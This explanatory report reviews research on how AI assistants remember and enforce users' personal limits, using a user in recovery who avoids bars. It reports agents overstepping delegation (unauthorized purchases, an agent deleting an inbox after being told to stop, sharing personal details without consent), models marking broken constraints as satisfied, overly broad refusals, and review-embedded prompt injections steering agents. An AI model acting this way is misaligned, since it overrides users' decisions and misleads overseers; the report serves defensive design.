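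Even when a record gives no reason for a boundary, people may infer one. Someone who reads "no bars or drinks" might guess that the user is in recovery, although religion, pregnancy, medication or taste would explain it equally well. Developers should therefore keep these records away from advertising systems and from other apps that don't need them.

Providers differ in how their assistants' memory handles sensitive information. In August 2026 Anthropic added a setting that keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory. OpenAI states that sensitive information may appear in ChatGPT's memory and recommends temporary chats for people who want to avoid this. A user who moves between assistants can't assume that each will treat a limit, or the reason for it, the same way.

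### Predicting what a person would allow

A record covers only what the user has said. The user in recovery may never have said whether the assistant can pay a deposit at a noodle restaurant, so it must either ask or predict the answer. *Preference Is Not Permission*, the shopping-agent study, tested how well such predictions work.

Shimizu and colleagues built shopping and hotel-booking cases from real reviews and purchase histories. They started with a product that suited the shopper, had good evidence behind it, could be returned, and cost a normal amount, and usually changed one of these factors at a time. Fifteen annotators played the shopper in 270 cases and chose the most they would let an agent do in each: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The researchers also told sixteen language models that the shopper had delegated the purchase, and gave them the same kinds of cases.

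The models often overstepped, buying 89% of the time even when told that a product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. When the evidence was missing or contradictory, their decisions depended heavily on the shopper's instructions. They held back in essentially every fashion case under the most cautious wording, but in only 60% under the most permissive. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. People were more careful, withholding permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments even when every factor was favourable.

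An explicit limit worked much better. Under permissive instructions, price had little effect on the models' choices as long as it stayed within the shopper's stated budget. When the price rose to 20% above the budget, they went ahead with the purchase in only 0.4% of cases. The budget was in the prompt, so this doesn't show that a model would follow a limit stated months earlier. The result does favour limits that the software can state precisely.

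Shimizu and colleagues then fitted small statistical models, which they call gates, to predict each annotator's choices. A gate fitted to a person's own earlier choices predicted their remaining ones with a median accuracy of about 72% (55–93% across annotators). A gate fitted to other people's choices reached only 30–68%. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time.

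For the simpler question of whether a person would allow an automatic purchase, 30–40 of their own choices were enough to reach a median accuracy of 79%. One of the strongest personal models averaged 82%, compared with 68% for always guessing that person's more common answer. That model also used other annotators' data through shrinkage, the pull toward the average described earlier, so the study is not evidence that other people's data is useless.

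A gate trained on shopping cases did about as well as guessing on hotel cases, and the reverse was also true. Accuracy fell from 83–91% within one domain to 31–32% across the two. One member of the research team labelled all 270 cases, so this result is more a warning than a general finding. Still, it gives developers a reason not to treat permission to reorder socks as permission to book a hotel.

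The human judgments are also a shaky standard. The annotators were imagining someone else's purchases, and they agreed little, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each annotator's choices predicted their other choices well, which shouldn't happen if they had answered carelessly, so some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between people. But nobody judged the same case twice, so the study can't show how stable those differences are.

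Shimizu and colleagues tested two ways to hold the models back. In one, they turned each annotator's gate into a short policy card with rules such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the prompt. Averaged across the models, the share of unauthorized cases in which the agent bought anyway fell by 35 percentage points. It fell from 74% to 20% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 87% to 48% for one Qwen model. The share of purchases that people would have allowed but the agents failed to make also rose, from 15% to 36%. The cards came from the same cases as the test, so the experiment shows how well models follow a card, not how well the card predicts new decisions.

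The other method ignored individual differences. A separate, cheaper model checked whether the product information answered the shopper's known concern. If it did not, the agent had to ask the shopper. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, for all sixteen models. Under the most permissive instructions, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 for a system that always asked. However, the check looked for the same flaw that the researchers had built into the cases, and they have not tested it in a real shop.

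### What other people's data may decide

Shimizu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by applying a general evidence check to everyone as a minimum standard and setting a personal threshold above it. A developer could extend this to boundaries by limiting the role of other people's data according to what the user has already said.

| What the user has said | What other people's data may do |
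|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Supply a default, and make the assistant more cautious about risky actions |
| Something ambiguous | Suggest an interpretation or a question for the user to confirm |
| A clear limit | Suggest related cases to ask about, but never weaken the limit |

The best case for giving inference a larger role comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people which personal data an assistant could share with various services, then trained a system to predict the permission decisions people wanted automated. It combined each person's past decisions with those of similar users and was right 85.1% of the time. Adding similar users' decisions to the person's own history reduced the share of refusals that the system wrongly treated as permission from 17.9% to 15.2%.

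But the system still granted access in about one of every seven cases where a person had chosen "never share". For users with no history, it relied on details such as age and attitudes to privacy, and was right 66.9% of the time. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because most answers were permissive. When the recommendation from similar users was wrong, the system tended to follow it anyway. It did worst with people whose willingness to share varied from one area of life to another, and for one such person it was right only 49% of the time. The user in recovery could easily be like that, relaxed about almost everything except alcohol.

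Wu and colleagues recommend leaving uncertain cases to the user. At a stricter confidence threshold, their system was right 94.4% of the time but decided only about a quarter of the requests. The division in the table also limits what the system may infer from similar users' choices. They may turn a predicted "share" into a question, but they may not turn a recorded "never share" into permission, however confident the system is. Neither research team tested such a rule.

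If other people's data can only make an assistant stricter, mistaken inferences from that data will make it too strict. Wu and colleagues' system already refused 28.3% of the financial requests that people would have allowed. Someone who mentions being sober may be comfortable in a restaurant with a wine list and resent an assistant that steers them away from it. The assistant should therefore drop its cautious default as soon as the user says what they want.

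Interpreting a user's words also unavoidably draws on other people's data. The software takes "drinks" to mean alcohol, not coffee, because that is what most people mean when they pair the word with "bars". If most people who say "no bars" mean only that evening, the assistant has good reason to ask about duration before the user confirms the record. After the user confirms it, the same statistic doesn't justify shortening the limit.

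Questions can also pressure the user. Asking once whether a user's rule against bars covers brewery tours helps them clarify the rule. But if the assistant keeps asking whether they still want to avoid bars, on the grounds that most people like them, it is using the majority's taste to reopen a decision the user already made.

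## Getting the model to apply a boundary it has been given

Suppose the software holds a confirmed record of "never suggest bars or drinks", and the user in recovery asks again for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Four steps have to work for the record to affect the plan, and if any of them fails, the plan can include the same cocktail bar again.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
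|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The software puts the limit in the model's prompt | A search for notes about Singapore finds nothing about bars |
| Recall | The model can state the limit if someone asks | The limit sits among thousands of words, and the model misses it |
| Relevance | The model treats the limit as bearing on this request | The model takes the limit to cover nights out at home, not holidays |
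| Compliance | The answer stays within the limit | The model can state the limit and suggests a wine-pairing dinner anyway |

### Notes that never affect the answer

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) classifies an error as a retrieval failure if no relevant memory reached the model, and as a utilization failure if one did but the answer ignored it. A developer can therefore identify a retrieval failure by looking at the prompt.

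Both failures are common. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested assistants with direct questions about a memory and with requests for help that depended on it. In 21–27% of cases, memory systems answered the question correctly but didn't use the memory when helping. Models with the full history in the prompt did the same in 11–16% of cases. Of the memories that the memory systems left unused, 36% had never reached the prompt. A direct question usually names its subject, so a search finds the right note, but a request for help planning three days in Singapore shares no words with a note about bars.

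The simplest remedy is to put all of a user's boundaries in every prompt instead of searching for them, because most users will have few enough to fit. This solves retrieval but does not help with the other 64% of unused memories, which were already in the prompt and had no effect.

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) measured the remaining gap between knowing a user's preference and acting on it. They gave 16 systems the chat histories of 50 invented users and tested each of 1,000 preferences in two sessions, once by asking about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and once by setting a task it should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o answered 99.0% of the direct questions correctly but acted on only 37.9% of the preferences it knew. The best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds. Preferences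 related to health and therapy, which are the closest to a limit set by someone in recovery, consistently ranked lowest.

The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. An answer passed only if it accounted for the preference better than the same model's answer without memory, so a model that warns everyone about pollen would get no credit for warning this user.

### Judging whether the limit applies

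Models can also apply a stored preference too widely. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, the stored preference and the request were the same, but the circumstances differed so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6–18.3%.

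This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, but the two tests differ in how easy the preference is to notice. Lu and colleagues put it in a list of 16 notes and followed the list with a closely related request. Feng and colleagues spread preferences through a long history and then set tasks that didn't mention them. So a model may overlook a limit on alcohol when it plans a holiday, but apply the same limit too readily when someone asks about drinks.

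Applying a boundary too widely is often a safer mistake than applying it too narrowly. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and finding another shop. This advice fails the test because a preference about coffee should give way to a budget. If the user had set a boundary against urn coffee, the same advice would have been correct.

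Applying the limit too broadly can still deny the user help they want. If the user in recovery asks what to give a colleague who collects whisky, an assistant that refuses to discuss whisky has misread the limit. The model can avoid this only if its prompt includes the user's original sentence and the exceptions and scope the user confirmed.

Telling models to be more careful helped mainly when they had answers to choose from. Lu and colleagues added an instruction to distinguish whether a memory is true from whether it applies. On the multiple-choice test, Opus 5's misuse of preferences fell from 11.5% to 3.6%. When models wrote their own answers, they still used the preference in both situations.

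### The pull toward popular answers

To show that a model made a mistake because of other people's preferences, and not because it failed to use a note about the user, an experiment has to check which way the model errs. In their study of group preference collapse, Lyu and colleagues showed models an image and asked whether a particular user would like what it depicted. They counted a wrong "yes" as collapse only if the item was more popular than the user's own choice. For example, if a user's pastime is pottery, which three people in the dataset share, wrongly saying that the user likes yoga, which fifteen people like, is collapse, but wrongly saying that the user likes something only two people like is an ordinary error.

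Without further training, nine models made collapse errors on 50–72% of the relevant questions, even when the prompt included the user's preferences. Conventional fine-tuning on all users' data lowered the rate to about a third for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small image-and-text model, but left it at about 65% for another model of similar size.

Lyu and colleagues' remedy, PrefMoE, stores what a user shares with everyone separately from what is peculiar to them. For each of five categories, such as travel or fashion, it represents the user's preference as

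z = z̄ + Δ

where z̄ is a prototype, the average over all training users, and Δ is the user's personal residual. The real quantities are long lists of numbers, but one number is enough to show the idea. If the average taste for evening drinks is +0.8 and this user's is −1, PrefMoE stores +0.8 and −1.8. Joint training on many users tends to wash out rare tastes, so the method then works to preserve the −1.8.

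During training, the model learns to respond similarly for users who share a preference and differently for those who don't, with extra emphasis on rare preferences. Invented users, made by recombining real users' preferences, supply combinations that the data lacks. A penalty discourages the residuals from duplicating each other or the average. The model also has a small set of additional weights for each category, and a router sets how much each set contributes to the answer, so a question about clothes can draw mainly on the user's fashion residual.

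On LLaVA-1.5-7B, PrefMoE reduced collapse from 34.25% to 12.33% and raised accuracy on preference questions from 44.13% to 67.33%. Separate storage alone was not enough. Giving rare preferences extra weight raised accuracy by four points but barely changed collapse. Adding the invented users and the penalty on duplication then cut collapse from 33% to 15%.

The dataset is small, with 50 users and 750 preference questions in the test, and only some of those questions can reveal collapse. The published percentages are consistent with 219 such questions, which would mean errors fell from 75 to 27.

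It is also unclear how much of the collapse comes from popularity. Only a "yes" can count as a collapse error, so a model that says yes to everything scores badly even if it has learned nothing about what is popular. The fine-tuned model made collapse errors on 31.8% of questions about items that at most four users liked, and on 37.9% of questions about items that nine or more liked. A strong pull toward popular choices should produce a steeper rise, especially since the definition of a collapse error already makes popular items more likely to count. A general tendency to say yes probably explains part of the 34.25% collapse rate.

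The accuracy figures are better evidence that people with unusual tastes are worse off. After conventional fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was about 50% for common preferences and 28% for rare ones. PrefMoE raised these figures to 73% and 53%, which still left users with rare preferences 20 points behind.

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) isolates the influence of group preferences more cleanly by keeping each user's history of films or music fixed and adding only a cue about gender, age or both. Across three language models and two datasets, the recommendations shifted toward items popular with the group named in the cue. Prompts reworded without mentioning identity controlled for the effects of wording. Moving the group's popular items down the list reduced the shift but modestly lowered recommendation quality. A developer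 can avoid some of the problem by leaving age and gender out of the prompt when the request doesn't need them.

Both studies concern preferences. They make it plausible that popular tastes also make a model less likely to follow a user's stated limit, but they don't show how often that happens.

### Repeating a rule while breaking it

A model can also break a rule it can recite. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduced a test called DriftBench, in which seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs. Each brief listed five to eight hard constraints and several banned moves. Some conversations ended after one answer. In others, the user said "Continue", or pressed for improvements over six turns with requests such as "Make it more novel". A fourth version added checkpoints where the model had to go back over the brief.

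After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the brief. The question never appeared in the main conversation, so it could not remind the model of the brief there. Across the 2,116 runs he analysed, restatements in the longer conversations were 97.3% accurate on average, and much of the shortfall came from answers cut off by a length limit.

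The proposals were much less faithful. Kruthof counted a run as "knows but violates" if the model restated the brief correctly but its final proposal broke at least one hard constraint. When users pressed for improvements, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge of the same runs, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. By both judges' ratings, pressure made proposals less faithful, but the number rated unfaithful depended on the judge. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a test in an audit.

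Most of these failures were minor. By the Opus judge's ratings, 91.1% of the runs that counted as violations only stretched a constraint. For the user in recovery, a comparable stretch might be suggesting a restaurant and praising its wine list. Human raters also found some outright violations that the judge missed. The share of runs in which raters saw an outright violation rose from 7.7% after a single answer to 36.6% under pressure.

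The headline rates also overstate the risk to someone with one limit, because a run counts as a failure if the model breaks any one of several constraints. If a model independently breaks each of six constraints in 5% of its proposals, 26% of its proposals will break at least one. The failure rate per constraint under pressure was between 2.6% and 15.2%, depending on the model.

Models followed prohibitions, the constraints in DriftBench's briefs closest to "never suggest bars", most reliably. Proposals failed to satisfy them 2.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. This is encouraging, but the requests in DriftBench pushed models to add things, which is more likely to exceed a budget than to break a ban. If a user asks three times for livelier evenings in Singapore, however, each request pushes the model directly toward the bars they ruled out.

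The timing suggests that models reacted to requests for improvement rather than gradually losing track of the brief. Gemini Flash-Lite's share of unfaithful proposals rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, after one such request, and stayed about the same after that. GPT-5.4's share hardly changed under the same requests.

Asking models to check their own work did not reveal the constraints they had broken. Kruthof asked the models to include a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Of the 229 broken constraints that appeared in these checklists, the models marked 223 as satisfied and flagged none as broken.

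DriftBench shows that a recent request can outweigh an earlier rule. It does not show that models are pulled toward other people's tastes, because the constraints concerned research plans, no user had set them for personal reasons, and the test does not compare popular choices with unpopular ones.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found the same split in more ordinary conversations. They gave seven models a lasting rule, such as a word limit, an answer format or a character to play, then continued the conversation on related subjects for up to 12 turns. The models failed in 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those failures (88.6%) they could still restate the rule. One model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could restate the rule in a similar share of theirs (84.4%).

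One of their examples is close to a personal boundary. A user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones. Many other failures had less to do with boundaries. In a follow-up with 50-turn conversations, models could always restate numerical rules but followed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the model's own answer, which a model doesn't need to do to leave out a bar.

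A model can also follow a rule without restating it. In another small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in six of ten tests but restated it in only one. A developer who asks the assistant "what are my limits?" therefore learns little about how it will behave.

### Longer conversations and more rules

*SEQUOR* measured how rule-following changes during a conversation, using 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues took the rules from real chats and tested eleven models. An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force.

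| Rules in the conversation | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule from the start | 26% |
| Three rules from the start | 38% |
| One rule, with two more added later | 63% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% |

The 63% figure reflects both a longer conversation and more rules, because it compares one rule at the first turn with three at the last. A model that follows each rule 85% of the time, independently, follows all three only 61% of the time. The 38% figure is a fairer measure of the effect of length, since those conversations had three rules throughout.

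Some of the loss may also be a retrieval failure. When a conversation grew too long for a model, the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule. This can't explain the last row of the table, where every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level and then fell again, often faster than before. A recently stated rule therefore has more effect than an old one, which is a reason to repeat a boundary near each new request.

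In Zhu and Yuan's results, the size of the decline depends on the model. Average success across all seven models was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a smaller test of three models, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 100% to 95.0%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 54.0% to 32.5%. The paper reports an overall score of 98.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but category scores that average 89%, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one performs better than another.

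Neither test concerns other people's tastes. *SEQUOR* covers rules about the style, form and length of answers and by design excludes rules about their content, such as a rule against suggesting bars.

### When companions want something else

An older test is closer to the case of the user in recovery. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models facts about a user's severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma. After a few trivia questions, the user asked whether to do something that the fact made dangerous. The test had 337 cases in each of five scenarios, which differed in who else was involved.

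| Who else was involved | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 75.1% |
| One person who wanted the risky activity | 52.7% |
| Two people who wanted it | 46.6% |
| Three people who wanted it | 43.2% |

To pass, a model only had to mention the user's problem and take it into account. Models generally did much better in a control scenario, where three companions had wishes unrelated to the activity, than when companions wanted the risky activity. Most of the drop therefore came from the conflict rather than the extra names and details.

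Pass rates also depended on the order and wording of the conversation and on who had the medical problem. Models did worse when the crucial fact came in the middle of the conversation instead of at the start. With two companions who wanted the activity, the pass rate was 47.8% for an excited question about a rare opportunity and 55.3% for a neutral one. When the companion had the medical problem and the user wanted the activity, the best model's pass rate fell from 84.9% to 64.9%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 1.3% to 42.4%.

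Alberts and colleagues describe this as a bias toward the desires of the many over the safety of the few, and suspect that training for general likeability causes it. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the training. The companions were people in the conversation, not the millions of users whose choices shape a model. The result shows that models treat a hard limit as a preference to be weighed against the companions' wishes.

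The pass rates are now mainly of historical interest because the models are from 2024, but situations like planning an evening with friends who want to go to a bar still come up.

### Comparing the remedies

The table converts the main results into failure rates. The tests count failures differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Remedy | Problem it addressed | Failures without it | Failures with it |
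|---|---|---|---|
| "Be helpful and harmless" (Alberts and colleagues) | Weak use of known facts | 52.2% | 48.5% |
| Instruction to consider the user's own risks (Alberts and colleagues) | Weak use of known facts | 52.2% | 5.4% |
| Checkpoints, Qwen3-235B (Kruthof) | Weak instruction following | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Checkpoints, Llama-3.3-70B (Kruthof) | Weak instruction following | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| One reminder, Gemini-3.1-Pro (Zhu and Yuan) | Weak instruction following | 46.0% | 34.4% |
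| Rule repeated every turn, with checks and retries, Gemini-3.1-Pro (Zhu and Yuan) | Weak instruction following | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| The memory system Mem0, GPT-4o-mini (Feng and colleagues) | Unused memories | 83.7% | 45.4% |
| PrefMoE, LLaVA-1.5-7B (Lyu and colleagues) | Pull toward popular choices | 34.3% | 12.3% |

The most effective instruction Alberts and colleagues tested was a single sentence, placed just before the user's question, asking the model to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints". A general request to be harmless achieved almost nothing, presumably because the activities in the test are harmless for most people. But the conversations were short, the dangers were obvious, and the sentence told the model to consider exactly what the test measured, so a developer should expect a smaller gain for a limit on alcohol in a long travel plan.

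Checkpoints helped some models and not others, perhaps because the user kept pressing for changes afterward. Kruthof also tried a separate model that named the broken constraints after each turn. This clearly reduced violations for only one of the four models he reports, Gemini Flash-Lite.

Zhu and Yuan's more thorough method repeats the active rule to the model at every turn, rewrites it in a form a program can check, and has the model try again if its answer fails the check. About 62% of the improvement came from repeating the rule, which increased the amount of text processed by 13%. Rewriting the rule contributed 14% of the improvement, and checking and retrying contributed 24%.

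Repeating an outdated rule also makes models more likely to obey it. When a user had changed or withdrawn a rule but the software kept inserting the old version, models obeyed the old version in 26 of 35 tests. They did so once when the software inserted no rule, and never when it inserted the updated one. The software should therefore read the boundary from its current record each time it inserts it, not from a copy made earlier in the conversation.

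PrefMoE is the only remedy in the table aimed at other people's influence, and it suits preferences better than boundaries. It stores what it has learned as numbers that a user can't read or correct, and it needs training on each user's data. Its overall accuracy fell from 67.5% to 60.7% after ten rounds of changes to users' preferences. A developer might use something like it to stop the assistant from assuming that everyone likes what most people like, but should keep a boundary such as "never suggest bars or drinks" as text.

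Even the lowest failure rate in the table is too high for a limit that should always hold. If 5.4% of answers fail independently, a user who makes 20 relevant requests has a 67% chance of seeing at least one failure. Better prompting can make violations rarer, but stopping the rest requires a check outside the model.

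## Enforcing a boundary outside the model

A check outside the model is software that checks what the assistant is about to show or do against the user's recorded limit, and stops anything that breaks it. Even an imperfect check helps a lot. If 5.4% of answers break the limit and the check catches nine in ten of those, the chance that a user who makes 20 relevant requests sees a failure falls from 67% to about 10%. But a check loses much of its value if the software can weigh the limit against the benefits of breaking it.

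### Penalties and constraints

Let B(y) be the predicted benefit of a suggestion y, and let V(y) be 1 if the suggestion breaks the user's limit and 0 if it doesn't. Software that uses a penalty of size c will

choose the y that maximizes B(y) − c × V(y)

Software that uses a constraint will

choose the y that maximizes B(y), among those with V(y) = 0

Suppose the user in recovery asks what to do on Saturday evening, and the penalty is 3.

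| Suggestion | Predicted benefit | Score with the penalty | Score with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop bar where three friends are meeting | 6.0 | 3.0 | Excluded |
| Ordinary cocktail bar | 3.5 | 0.5 | Excluded |
| Night market | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| River walk | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The penalty puts the ordinary bar last, so a developer who tests it only on ordinary bars will think it works. The rooftop bar still ranks first because its predicted benefit is large enough to outweigh the penalty. A penalty of 4 would put it below the night market, but only at the current scale of the scores. If a retrained model doubled every predicted benefit, the rooftop bar would beat the night market again, by 8 to 5. The constraint excludes both bars whatever their predicted benefits.

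The same choice arises when developers train a model to meet a requirement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty sizes spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The smaller penalties left the average at 54% or less, while the larger ones raised it to 75% or more and reduced accuracy. A method that adjusts the penalty during training until the model meets the requirement hit the target at 15 of 20 settings. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

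Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters more for a boundary. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. An auditor can check a stated limit, such as zero bar suggestions, and can see if it has been relaxed. However, Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model may meet a constraint on its training data and still break it on new data, so training with a constraint does not replace checking each answer.

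*Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (2020) warns that treating a shopper's earlier comments as hard constraints, with attributes matched exactly, usually leads to worse recommendations. It instead trains a recommender to keep violations below a chosen level. Allowing some violations suits a shopper who asked for black shoes but might like navy ones. A hard constraint is a better fit for a user who rules out bars, because that user has already accepted that some evenings will be less exciting.

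The social network X uses both designs. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X's software removes posts that contain a user's muted keywords, or that come from accounts they have muted or blocked, before it scores the rest. For the "not interested" button, a model instead predicts how likely the user is to press it on each post. The software adds this prediction, with a negative weight, to a total score that also includes predicted likes, replies and other reactions. A post can therefore rank highly even if the user is fairly likely to press "not interested".

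Changing any weight in such a sum also changes how much a refusal counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X cut the weight on a predicted reply from 13.5 in its 2023 formula to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. If the negative weights stayed the same, one predicted rejection now cancels 2.7 times as many predicted replies as before, although no user changed a setting. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the 2023 formula's high weight on negative feedback but argued that explicit controls would be far better.

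### Where a check can sit

A bar can reach the user by several routes, and no single check covers them all.

| Place | What a check there catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | Venues tagged as bars, however popular | Bars with wrong or missing tags, and places the model names from its own knowledge |
| Ranking | A sponsored bar added after the first filter, or a restaurant promoted for its wine list | The words the model later uses to describe a permitted place |
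| Generated text | "Cocktails around Club Street", and with a good checker "a nightcap with a view" | A bar mentioned only by its name or address |
| Tool call | A table booked at a bar, or a prepaid wine pairing | A suggestion that never leads to a booking |
| Notification | "Happy hour near you" | Messages that a partner company sends directly |

**Candidate selection.** Filtering at this stage takes little computation, but it depends on the tags and may miss a bar that a hotel lists as a "sky lounge". It may also leave too little to recommend. *PCN-Rec* (2026), which checks lists of recommended films against rules, separates failures of the method from cases in which the candidates contain no permitted list. In those cases, the assistant should search more widely or say that it found nothing, because falling back on the unfiltered list would bring back the bars.

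**Ranking.** A check on the final list repeats some of this work, but it can catch items that entered late and problems with the list as a whole. For example, five restaurants known for their wine may each be permitted, but an evening spent visiting all five would center on drinking.

A language model can write about places that were never in a candidate list, so the finished answer needs a separate check. A list of banned words would block "cocktails" but miss "a nightcap", and banning "bar" would also remove sushi bars. A second model that reads for meaning should catch the paraphrase. Neither would catch "your friends are meeting on the hotel roof at nine" unless the software looks up what is on the roof. A question such as "Shall I find somewhere livelier for Saturday?" may lead to a jazz club or a bar, so the check must also cover the model's next answer.

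The check also has to finish before the user sees the text, so if the assistant displays words as the model writes them, the software must hold some back. After blocking an answer, the software can have the model try again, but it shouldn't announce "I removed a cocktail bar", because that would mention the bar anyway. A developer should test the checker on mistakes the assistant has made, since a checker model similar to the assistant's may fail to recognise the same bars.

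A **tool call** is the structured command an agent sends to book, pay or delete. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop. Software between the agent and the mailbox could have held each deletion until she confirmed it. The consequence rules in that study and Shimizu and colleagues' separate evidence check for purchases both work at the tool call.

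Structured commands are easier to check than prose. In an airline example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent must set the number of bags to 0 if the user declines baggage, and software can verify that number exactly. Checking a conditional limit also requires facts. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a user who wanted to cancel a flight only if it was refundable. Without a check, the agent misread the refund rules, got the user's approval based on that mistake and cancelled the flight. With the check, the system found that the booking didn't qualify, kept it and offered to refer the user to a person. This is a single example, but it shows why a check should read the booking record itself, since a user may approve an action because the agent gave them the wrong facts.

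Developers should apply these checks to less autonomous agents too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents and found 261 in which an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. Agents with less autonomy accounted for 170 of these. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, these figures don't show how often agents overstep.

A marketing or location service may write alerts without checking the chat model or the boundary record. A happy-hour alert that arrives when the user is a few steps from the bar could do more harm than a bar listed in an itinerary. The service should check the record when it sends the alert, because it may have queued the message before the user set the limit. In some incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, people could deal with unwanted behaviour only by switching off a whole capability. Here,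 a user might have to give up flight-delay alerts to avoid happy-hour alerts.

### How well agents follow standing rules

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested what agents do with a user's standing rules when a platform has other aims. All 17 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model worked for a simulated user on simulated booking sites and received a request, dated notes about the user, 12 personal details, a page of six options and a checkout form. The user's rules included buying the cheapest option that met their requirements, staying within a budget, and asking before sharing two named details, such as a phone number.

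The benchmark has 1,920 booking scenarios, made from 192 situations. Each situation has a plain version and nine versions with a single change each, such as a sponsored listing or a new request partway through. Another 288 scenarios involve cancelling a subscription. Liu set some scenarios aside for development and reports booking results on the other 1,510.

To succeed, an agent had to place the right order, share nothing unnecessary, get consent and approval where the rules required them, and report accurately. Success ranged from 2% for the smallest model to 82% for Gemma-4-31B. A hand-written program that received the same information succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question. Another program succeeded every time by asking before each step, but it asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. Models that asked more unnecessary questions tended to succeed less often, partly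 because the smallest ones kept repeating themselves.

Requests for data and instructions hidden in reviews affected agents far more than ordinary sales tactics did.

| Change to the site | What the agent did | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "recommended" fields on the form | Sent a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| A review telling AI assistants to disclose two details | Sent at least one of them | 0.7% | 41% |
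| A review telling AI assistants to book a pricier option | Booked it | 12% | 33% |
| A countdown and scarcity banner on that option | Booked it | 11% | 14% |
| A "sponsored" label and top position for that option | Booked it | 11% | 12% |

The most common breach occurred without any pressure on the agent. In 22% of the plain scenarios, agents shared a detail without asking, even though the user wanted to be asked first. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the user might well have agreed, but the agent didn't let them decide. Only 43% of situations involved a needed detail of this kind, so agents failed to ask in about half the cases where they should have.

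Liu tried several remedies on two of the models. A checklist in the prompt raised success by 9 percentage points on one and 5 on the other. A filter that hid promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields from the agent raised it by 5 and 4 points. The best result closed only 15% of the gap to the hand-written program.

The filter reduced the sharing of unnecessary details, in one model from 8.8% of scenarios to 0.3%. It could not fix the skipped questions because it controlled what the agent saw rather than what it sent. A check on the outgoing form could hold back a phone number until the log contains the user's consent. Liu did not test such a check, but the benchmark's scoring program finds these breaches by searching the form for the user's details and the log for their consent. Software could run much the same search before sending the form.

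The cancellation scenarios test the effect of an explicit refusal. In the obstructed versions, the site warned about lost benefits, offered a discount or a one-month pause, and showed an exit survey. When the user had ruled out offers, discounts, pauses and downgrades in advance, none of 1,343 attempts ended with the agent accepting one. When the user asked to cancel without ruling these out, agents accepted 58 offers and 110 pauses in another 1,343 attempts. Four models accounted for all of these, and one of them accepted an offer or pause in every attempt.

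This is good evidence that an advance refusal helps, especially one that names the likely alternatives, as the record for the user in recovery does. But the agents had the rule available throughout a short task, so the result doesn't show that a refusal would still work months later. Resisting an offer also doesn't guarantee success, since five models sometimes failed to complete the cancellation even with the rule.

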